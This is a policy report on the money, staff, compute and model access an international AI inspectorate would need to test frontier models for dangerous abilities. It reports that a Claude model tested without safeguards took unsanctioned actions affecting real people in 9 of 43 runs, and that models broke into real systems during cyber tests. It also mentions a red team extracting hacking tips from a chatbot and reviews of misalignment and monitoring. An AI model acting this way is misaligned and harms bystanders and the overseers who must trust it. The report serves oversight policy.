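AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Those figures fit a single power law only if the exponent a is about 0.9 or higher. Scaling up from The Last Ones (30 million tokens for 20 hours) with the same law gives only 50–60 million tokens for a 40-hour week. However, a budget has to exceed the fewest tokens a successful attempt has used, or most attempts will run out. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A billion tokens per attempt is therefore a cautious budget for week-long tasks, though some may need far less.

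Other researchers have found a looser link between human time and tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to mathematical puzzles and got an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4, but human time explained only about half of the variation. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), 11.1% of the coding tasks that experts rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The law is good enough for planning the budget of a whole test, but inspectors can't use it to decide when to give up on a particular task.

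### The bill for one test

Suppose inspectors give a model ten attempts at each of the 78 cyber tasks, with 50 million tokens for each attempt:

78 × 10 × 50 million = 39 billion tokens

AISI reported in March that a run with this limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the 780 runs would cost about $7,800, or at most $47,000. In mid-2026, OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.5 were $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, according to Tunguz's *AI model inflation*. At those prices, 39 billion tokens would cost about $230,000 if an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. AISI paid less because runs end when the model succeeds, and because developers charge much less for text a model has already read.

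With week-long tasks and a billion tokens per attempt, the same test needs 780 billion tokens. Multiplying AISI's costs by 20 gives an average of $156,000 and a maximum of about $940,000. The undiscounted list price is about $4.7 million. That is expensive for one test of one model, but a government could pay it.

The cost of testing grows with the number of models, dangers and set-ups that inspectors cover. If they examined 20 models a year for three kinds of danger, and tried five set-ups each time to find the one that gets the best performance, they would run 300 tests. On week-long tasks, those tests would use 234 trillion tokens and cost between $47 million and $280 million at AISI's rates. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At that rate, Meta's staff would use as many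 tokens in about four months as the inspectorate would in a year.

Long attempts also add to L_run, the part of the lag spent running and checking a test. With 25 tokens read for each one written, an attempt of a billion tokens includes about 38 million written ones. At 35 written tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumed users would accept, the attempt takes nearly 13 days. Faster service shortens this, but inspectors cannot divide one attempt among many machines. They could replace it with several shorter attempts, but McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from ten short attempts than older ones did. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones that used the same number of tokens in total.

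### How fast the bill grows

As models manage longer tasks, inspectors have to set longer tasks. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, in a year. The power law turns that into growth in tokens:

exponent 0.7: 5.9^0.7 ≈ 3.5 times a year

exponent 1.0: 5.9 times a year

If task length doubled every three months, token use would grow 7- to 16-fold a year. But newer models solved tasks with fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured this. The savings were uneven, and most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

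Token prices have fallen faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* puts the factor at 5 to 10 a year and gives reasons the fall might slow, including that small models that imitate larger ones seem more brittle. At either rate, a test that costs $940,000 this year would cost less than $40,000 in two years.

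But an inspectorate always needs the newest model, so it can't wait two years for the price to fall. The newest model's price has not been falling in the same way. Tunguz found that OpenAI's flagship price fell and then rose again, and that Google's prices had roughly tripled each year. If the price per token at the frontier stays flat, the cost of a test will grow as fast as the number of tokens it uses. A fixed budget that covers a full test today would then cover between a twelfth and a thirty-fourth of one two years from now.

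Falling prices do affect the danger itself. An attack that costs $1,000 in tokens this year may cost $10 to $40 in two years if prices fall 5–10 times a year. Testing on a very large budget therefore gives early warning of attacks that an ordinary criminal may not be able to afford now but soon will.

The supply of computing power is growing at about the same rate as the need. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, between the 3.5 and 5.9 derived above. A full test would therefore use a roughly constant share of the world's machines. An inspectorate could keep up if its computing power grew with the industry's, but not on a fixed grant.

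### Whose machines

The developers have far more computing power than any test needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The estimates have wide ranges, such as 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

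The upper estimate for the year's 300 tests, $280 million, is about 0.3% of what those two companies spend in a year at that pace. The tests would need an even smaller share of the companies' chips. Epoch AI estimated that the world's 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips could write about 6 billion tokens a second when running agents on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. At that rate, the test of 780 billion tokens would take 200 chips one day, and all 300 tests would take about 160 chips a year. Frontier models may be much larger than Kimi, but even ten times as many chips would be a tiny fraction of any big developer's fleet.

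AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power in Britain. The whole programme is worth about two weeks of OpenAI's spending, but it is ample for the tests described here. An inspectorate with similar access could use public machines to run open-weight models, simulated networks and the AI tools that read transcripts.

The inspectorate could not run a closed model on its own computers, because the developer keeps the model on machines it owns or rents. The inspectors would have to buy tokens like any other customer, accept free tokens, let the developer run the test, or obtain a copy of the model for a secure site.

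Inspectors who buy tokens don't depend on the developer's generosity, but they are subject to its prices and rate limits. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, which would make access to frontier models more expensive. Free tokens remove the cost, but whoever sets the budget also influences the score. A developer that offers 2.5 million tokens per task instead of 50 million can make its model look seven times less capable. If the developer runs the test itself, somebody has to check that it used the agreed set-up, and its staff may see tasks that the inspectors wanted to keep private. Running a copy of the model on a secure site avoids all these problems, but the developer has to hand over its most valuable asset.

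The most workable arrangement may be to require developers to supply the computing power for tests and let the inspectorate set the budget. Developers would find it hard to object to the cost, which would be a fraction of 1% of their spending. They would more likely object to an outsider's right to decide how long a test should last.

### Ways to test for less

Inspectors can save tokens by stopping early. AISI's optstop already ends a series of attempts when more of them would not change the result. To set the budget for a single attempt, Irregular has proposed looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It is high on tiny budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and on huge ones, where failing attempts keep running. The budget with the lowest cost per success is best for an attacker who wants to break in cheaply. It does not show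 what a patient attacker with a government's money could do, so an inspectorate worried about such attackers would have to test with larger budgets.

Forecasting offers larger savings. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that a model tends to succeed at each task within a fairly narrow range of token budgets. The curve for a whole test is smooth because these ranges differ between tasks. Using this pattern, they could distinguish successive generations of models with 20 attempts stopped at 1 million tokens. The full test has 107 tasks, with five attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, or nearly 27 billion tokens in all. Even if the short version needed 20 attempts at every task, it would use 8% as many tokens.

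Another shortcut is to predict a model's score without running the full test. *PACE* (2026) presents a method that predicts scores on four agent benchmarks from a small set of cheaper questions, with an average error under 4 points and at less than 1% of the full cost. The method ranks two models correctly about 85% of the time.

These methods learn from tasks that models have already solved, so they work best for existing abilities. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will be able to do. That is a serious limitation for an inspectorate, whose main job is to notice new abilities. It can use a forecast to judge that a model is about as good as expected and doesn't need a full test straight away, but not to rule out an unexpected ability.

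The remaining way to save computing power is to use large budgets only where the risk is high. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that getting the best out of a model is impractical across hundreds of tasks but feasible in a small sample. If inspectors gave a billion tokens per attempt to the ten most worrying cyber tasks and 50 million to the other 68, ten attempts at each would use 134 billion tokens instead of 780 billion. They could also keep budgets small wherever the curve has clearly flattened, as it did for medical advice. AISI is working on this approach, which it calls "minimum informative budgets", and would find those budgets by checking whether a larger one still lets a model solve harder tasks. But confirming that the curve is flat requires running at least a few attempts beyond the point where it seems to level off, and doing so again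 for every new generation of models.

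## Money and staff compared with the developers'

If developers had to supply the computing power for tests, an inspectorate would avoid what may be its largest expense. It would still have to pay the people who write the tests, get models to perform at their best and read the transcripts. Many people with those skills work for the companies it would inspect, and most of the others could get jobs there.

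### What public bodies have now

AISI has £66 million a year (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. Few public bodies that test AI have as much. The table compares it with other institutes and with the three treaty bodies that an inspectorate would most resemble. The treaty bodies' figures are rounded and date from the mid-2020s.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
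|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | £66 million | over 100 technical |
| CAISI, United States | $10 million ($84 million proposed) | 184 proposed |
| EU AI Office | part of the European Commission's budget | about 140 planned in 2024 |
| IAEA, nuclear safeguards only | roughly €160 million | roughly 900, with contractors |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | roughly €80 million | about 500 |
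| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) | roughly $130 million | about 300 |

CAISI has the least money, although it is in the country with the most frontier developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it and conceded that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

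The EU AI Office has more people, but only some of them work on testing, because the office also writes guidance, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models and promotes the use of AI.

The treaty bodies' budgets show what states will pay for inspection once they have agreed on it. The OPCW has 193 member states and runs on about as much money as AISI. The CTBTO's budget also covers the upkeep of some 300 monitoring stations that detect nuclear explosions. A new inspectorate with $90 million a year and 100 to 200 staff would therefore be ordinary for a treaty body and cheap for its members. If the 21 countries behind September's call for control of frontier AI split that budget evenly, each would pay about $4.3 million a year.

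### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the US centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. A minimal version, which would run basic tests and have little contact with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. IFP also calculated that the centre would have $850 million a year if the United States devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does to its own institute.

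IFP took a salary of $195,200 as the midpoint for technical staff and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, which gives about $351,000 a person. It then added 10% for other overheads, and on top of that 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing power. With 184 staff, these assumptions reproduce the total:

184 × $351,000 = $64.6 million

$64.6 million × 1.10 = $71.1 million

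$71.1 million × 1.18 = $83.9 million

Only $5.7 million of this is for computing power. A cyber test made up of week-long tasks costs $156,000 on average, so the whole allowance would pay for 36 such tests. The year of testing costed in the last section needed 300.

In its costing, IFP also assumed that tests can run for many years before they need major changes, so engineers could move from building tests to running them. If models outgrow tests within months, the engineers have to keep building new ones, and the inspectorate needs other people to run them. In a later paper on automated AI research, IFP called its own figure of $84 million and 184 staff a "minimum bar" and expected that managing a response to such research would take substantially more. Another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, had recommended $50–100 million.

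### What the developers spend

OpenAI's $50 billion for computing power in 2026 is about 570 times AISI's annual budget, or one AISI budget every 15 hours. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent the equivalent of AISI's annual budget about every 19 hours.

Those sums also pay for serving customers. For research alone, The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $4.3 billion. AISI's budget would have covered less than two and a half days of that spending. OpenAI's research spending has presumably risen since then, along with its computing budget. A developer can spend more on research than it earns, as OpenAI did, because investors cover the difference. To spend more, an inspectorate would have to wait for its member states to agree on the next budget.

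### Pay

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The Star. This is almost the same as IFP's midpoint salary for the US centre, which is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington.

An inspectorate on UN pay could compete with AISI for staff. Treaty bodies use the UN's professional pay scales. In Vienna, an experienced specialist at grade P-4 takes home very roughly $110,000–140,000 a year, including a cost-of-living supplement, and in most cases owes no national income tax on it. AISI's top rate of £145,000 comes to about £89,000 ($119,000) after British income tax and national insurance.

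An international inspectorate could not compete with the developers on pay. Many of AISI's staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. If such a package is worth $2 million a year, AISI's entire budget would pay for 44 people. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is more than AISI spends in a year.

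### Why people join

AISI has hired good people anyway, some of whom call their time there a government "tour of duty". The work is probably part of the attraction. The institute offers access to unreleased models, public supercomputers and the backing of the prime minister's office, a combination no university can match. Its founders modelled it on a startup rather than a ministry. The first senior hires probably made later ones easier. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

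Staff can also see the effect of their work. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who went to Harvard, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads the team that tries to get past models' safeguards. The team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. When it finds a fault like this, it tells the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

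The pay gap may make the supply of willing people look smaller than it is. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than giving up a salary, but if one signatory in twenty took a post for two years, the inspectorate would have 65 experienced researchers, about two-thirds as many as AISI's whole technical staff.

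A treaty body would find it harder to hire people who have worked on frontier models. International organisations recruit mainly from their member states and try to spread posts among them. If the United States and China stayed outside, most of these people would be citizens of non-members, and the founding treaty would have to allow the body to hire them. UN recruitment is also slow. The UN Secretariat aims to fill a post in 120 days and often takes longer. At the rate AISI measured, 120 days is most of a doubling time, so the tests a recruit was hired to work on might already be too easy by their first day.

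Three older treaty bodies, the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO, generally limit professional staff to about seven years of service. A similar limit would suit an AI inspectorate, though it should probably be shorter. It would fit people who want to serve for only a few years, and it would keep bringing in recruits with recent experience of how developers build models.

### Why people leave

The US centre shows how quickly an institute can lose its leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre hired a director in April and the government fired him within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, became acting head while keeping his other job. The centre has also lost other staff, and the government has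 renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

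No single government could do this to a treaty body's staff, but departures harm any organisation. In a group of 100, only a few people may know how to get the best out of a particular developer's models or why an old test gave odd results, and a replacement needs months to learn these things.

Borrowing staff is quicker than hiring them. The IAEA uses experts whom member states pay. IFP suggested that the US centre could borrow people from universities and other agencies, but thought such stopgaps would not be enough even for the minimal version. An AI inspectorate would borrow mostly from Britain, the United States and a few other countries with their own institutes, and developers might refuse to show an unreleased model to someone who will return to a foreign government in a year. IFP has also proposed that the US centre place its own staff inside frontier developers. They would learn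 about research projects and internal use of new models much earlier than they could from outside, but they might also come to share the company's views.

### Shares in the companies under inspection

The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a developer, and many own shares in it. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and is now its chair, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and The Star reported in 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At those valuations, a $100,000 stake would have grown to $22.5 million, or somewhat less after dilution by new investors.

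An inspectorate could require every recruit to give up their shares, as he did, but some of the best candidates would then stay away. It could pay recruits for the gains they give up, but compensating four people with stakes like the one in the example would cost more than AISI's yearly budget. It could also let them keep their shares and bar them from testing their former employer's models. But there are only five to ten developers to inspect, and perhaps two or three of them would supply most of the recruits, so this would stop the inspectors who know a company's models best from examining them.

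Inspectors who expect to work for a developer after their term may also hesitate to embarrass one. Requiring them to wait a year or two would help, but it would also make the inspector's job less attractive. AISI's experience suggests that enough people will accept some sacrifice to staff an institute of 100. It is weaker evidence about a body several times that size, which would have to hire people less committed to the cause.

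### What inspectors' own use of AI would cost

Salaries are no longer the whole cost of a researcher. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that comes to:

$2,400 × 230 = $552,000 a person

100 inspectors: $55 million

184 inspectors: $102 million

An inspectorate whose staff used AI as much as OpenAI's researchers do would spend more on it than on their salaries. For 100 inspectors, the cost would be 63% of AISI's budget. For 184 staff, it would exceed the $84 million proposed for the US centre. IFP expected one support worker for every six to ten technical and policy staff, and leaving out the support workers would still put the cost at $87–92 million.

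IFP's allowance for computing power comes to $31,000 per employee per year, or $134 per working day. That is about an eighteenth of OpenAI's median, and it must also cover the cost of the tests.

The heaviest users cost far more than the median. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, or $5.3 million a year. Sixteen inspectors at that rate would cost $84 million a year. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. Two more doublings would take the bill for 184 people to $406 million. Such growth can't last long, but it makes any budget that a treaty fixes for several years look risky.

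List prices overstate what this costs OpenAI, which runs its own models and doesn't pay itself a profit margin. An inspectorate would pay close to the list price unless it negotiated a discount, so the same work would cost it more. But researchers who pay nothing for AI probably use it for many things that are barely worth doing. Inspectors who had to pay would drop those uses first, and might get most of the benefit for much less money.

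### Whether inspectors need that much

Testing a model takes far less work than building one. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, on less than 0.2% of what OpenAI spends on computing power. The ratio between an inspectorate's budget and a developer's is therefore a poor guide to whether the inspectorate can do its job. That depends on how many models and dangers it has to cover and how often its tests need replacing.

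The figures above give a rough budget. IFP's 184 staff, with overheads and contractors but without computing power, cost $78 million. If each used a quarter as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, the total would be about $104 million. If each used as much as that researcher, it would be $180 million, roughly what states pay for nuclear safeguards. Both totals assume that developers supply the computing power for the tests. If the inspectorate had to buy it, the year's 300 tests would add between $47 million and $280 million, bringing the higher total to between $227 million and $460 million. The upper figure is less than 1% of OpenAI's computing budget for the year, but 5.5 times what IFP proposed and 46 times what Congress gave the US centre.

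The argument that an inspectorate needs less money because its job is smaller is weaker for building tests than for running them. Building a sound task that the newest model can't do is research, much like the work developers' staff do with $2,400 of AI a day. If those researchers get faster by using more AI, new abilities will arrive sooner, and inspectors will have less time to prepare for each one. An inspectorate can do well on a thousandth of a developer's spending, but if its staff work at last year's speed, it will fall behind however small its job is.

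### Agents in place of staff

AI agents might make up for the staff that an inspectorate can't hire. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed about 75% of the time on the complex code that serves models to users.

How much human time this saves depends on checking. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If a person has to redo every failure from the beginning, the human time left is

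c + (1 − p) × t

The agent therefore saves time only if checking takes less than p × t. With a three-hour task and half an hour of checking, OpenAI's success rates would give:

| Work | Agents' success rate | Human hours left out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks, March 2026 | 23% | 2.8 |
| Research tasks, October 2026 | 46% | 2.1 |
| Checking on training runs | 79% | 1.1 |
| Code for serving models | 25% | 2.75 |

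At the October rate, 100 people could do the work of about 140, compared with about 107 at the March rate. If success rates keep rising at anything like this pace, agents will add more to an inspectorate's capacity than any budget increase its members are likely to agree on. Inspectors could probably soon hand agents much of the work of watching tests, since it resembles watching a training run, but building sealed environments is closer to the infrastructure code that agents still mostly get wrong. Half an hour is also optimistic for checking a test result when models cheat, and a missed error in a safety finding is more serious than a bug in an experiment.

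Agents would also change which people the inspectorate needs. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The inspectorate's staff would be left to choose which dangers to test for and decide whether a result is valid. An inspectorate that relied heavily on agents would need fewer junior engineers, but its remaining staff would have to be very good, and developers pay the most for such people.

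A smaller staff could be paid more. The $64.6 million that IFP allowed for 184 people would cover 60 at about $1.08 million each, or a salary of about $600,000 on the same assumptions about other employment costs. That is well below a multimillion-dollar package, but three times what AISI can offer most of its staff. The UN's pay scales have no grade for such a salary, so the states founding an inspectorate would have to exempt it from those scales at the start.

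## When inspectors get to see a model, and on what terms

Even an inspectorate with enough money and good staff has to wait until a developer lets it use the model (L_access), and today developers mostly decide how long that takes.

### Four points at which testers could start

Developers could give testers access to a model during training, at the start of internal use, shortly before release, or only after release. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and testers could examine some of them. Internal use begins when the company's own staff and agents start working with the model.

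Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability one month before its training ends. The company then uses it internally for two months, gives it to selected partners, and releases it to the public a month later. The table shows how long inspectors would wait and how much the frontier's time horizon would grow in the meantime.

| When inspectors get in | Wait | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
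|---|---|---|---|
| During training, with monthly checks | up to 1 month | up to 1.2 times | up to 1.4 times |
| Start of internal use | 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 30 days before partners get it | 2 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Public release | 4 months | 1.8 times | 4 times |

In this example, monthly checks during training gain little over access at internal use, but they gain much more if the ability appears early. If it appeared three months before the end of training, the wait under monthly checks would still be at most a month, but each of the other waits would be two months longer.

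Outside evaluators can already get access to models at the internal-use stage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This stage matters because a company's best model may not be available to outside customers. In mid-July 2026, for example, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally.

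Inspectors can also test a model too early. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment and later received a newer checkpoint. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate (3 out of 10 is consistent with about 7% to 65%), but a single completion is enough to show that the model can do it. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of the frontier as much as a new release can.

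A test result applies only to the version of the model that inspectors tested, so they would need to retest if the developer trained the model further. They would also need to know when this happened. The developer could give them a hash of each version, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does.

### What testers get to use

Most outside testers send the model text and receive its replies through an interface (API). This protects the developer's secrets but lets the developer decide how fast the testers can work.

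To learn what a model can do, testers also need a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals hide its abilities. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, it ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The unrestricted version gives the most informative results, but it could also do the most harm if it got out of the test.

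With the weights (the numbers that make up the model), inspectors could run it on their own secure machines as fast as their budget allowed. They could also train it further to draw out hidden abilities, or study its internal workings for signs that it recognises a test. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model from the day of release, but nobody outside the company has them earlier.

The developer's own test records can reveal an ability without any new test, and they also show failures that the developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. A fourth came to light in August because METR, an outside group, had asked for transcripts, and the staff assembling them noticed a set that the search had overlooked. Staff then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, of which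 Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged, and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But records cover only what the developer tried, so they can't replace the inspectors' own tests.

### What developers offer now

Companies give testers pre-release access voluntarily. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often share a single interface with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said both problems arise because testers depend on the companies' goodwill and have to "stay on their good side".

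The US government has the most formal arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

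President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for all developers. Developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which may be well before public release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of cyber ability. The order does not mention biological weapons or automated AI research, and it rules out any mandatory licence.

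Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that by late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models and the White House was pressing Meta to join. The government finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The Federation recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, but concedes that this would take extra time.

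Some critics doubt that developers can refuse the government access in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If that is right, the American government already has something close to a right of access, but an international inspectorate does not. The developer and the government would have to choose the inspectorate together as a trusted partner, and it would get the model only after the government's 30 days had ended. Even this may be impossible. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In June the administration had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026).

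### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal power. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 calculations in training. The developer must then test the model and reduce serious risks. The Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse.

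The Act regulates models that developers put on the European market, so it gives the Commission little power over a model that a company keeps for itself. The Commission can examine a model mainly when documents are not enough or when its scientific panel raises an alarm, so this power is suited more to investigations than to routine testing. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act goes further on timing, suggesting at least 20 working days for most tests. Developers that sign it also agree to bring in independent evaluators in most cases.

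Laws in California and New York require developers to disclose information but give neither state a right to test models. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. An inspectorate that relied on quarterly summaries could already be three months behind when it began its own tests.

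### How a rate limit uses up the window

A 30-day window is worth little if the interface is slow. The cyber test costed earlier in the report, with 780 attempts of 50 million tokens each, uses up to 39 billion tokens. If the developer allows R tokens a minute, the test takes

days = total tokens ÷ (R × 1,440)

At 1 million tokens a minute, the test takes 27 days, which leaves three days for elicitation, checking and the report. At 10 million, it takes 2.7 days. Inspectors who tried five set-ups to find the model's best performance would need 135 days at the lower limit and 13.5 at the higher.

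Week-long tasks take even longer to test. With a billion tokens per attempt, the same test takes 54 days at a limit of 10 million tokens a minute. Raising the limit to 100 million would in theory cut this to 5.4 days, but a single attempt takes about 13 days at ordinary speeds.

Inspectors who are short of time will probably cut the token budget for each attempt. In seven days at 1 million tokens a minute, they can use about 10 billion tokens, or 13 million per attempt. If they share the interface equally with two other teams, each attempt gets only 4.3 million. If the horizon rises smoothly between AISI's two measurements (2 hours at 2.5 million tokens, 14 hours at 50 million), the inspectors would report about 6 hours when working alone and under 3 when sharing. Limited access alone would cause this difference, even if the developer hid nothing and the inspectors scored every attempt correctly.

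Developers don't need to limit inspectors' usage this tightly. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 implies that processing 10 million tokens a minute would take about four Blackwell chips, or 40 for a model that needs ten times as much computing power.

### What inspectors may tell the public

Late access also delays the public finding, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show. The report described the company's models as of 15 July, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is dated 20 October. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read an internal version, and examples missing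 from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

Their finding came 97 days after the date it described. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took 113 days. Published on 5 November, it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A delay of almost four months makes an early warning much less useful, because at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the frontier's horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in the meantime.

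By then METR had better access. Since October, six of its staff have worked with company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But they can publish less of what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and list much of what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Governments with their own inspectorate could have to trust it in the same way.

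### Whether a treaty right would remove the delay

With a treaty right of access, a developer could not offer three days instead of thirty or drop a tester that had embarrassed it. Older treaties show how fast such access can be. IAEA inspectors can visit many places on 24 hours' notice in states that have accepted its stronger rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of another with 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, though the inspected state can then delay their access to the site for up to 108 hours. No member has ever asked for one, presumably because accusing another state is politically risky. An AI inspectorate would therefore need routine access that does not require an accusation.

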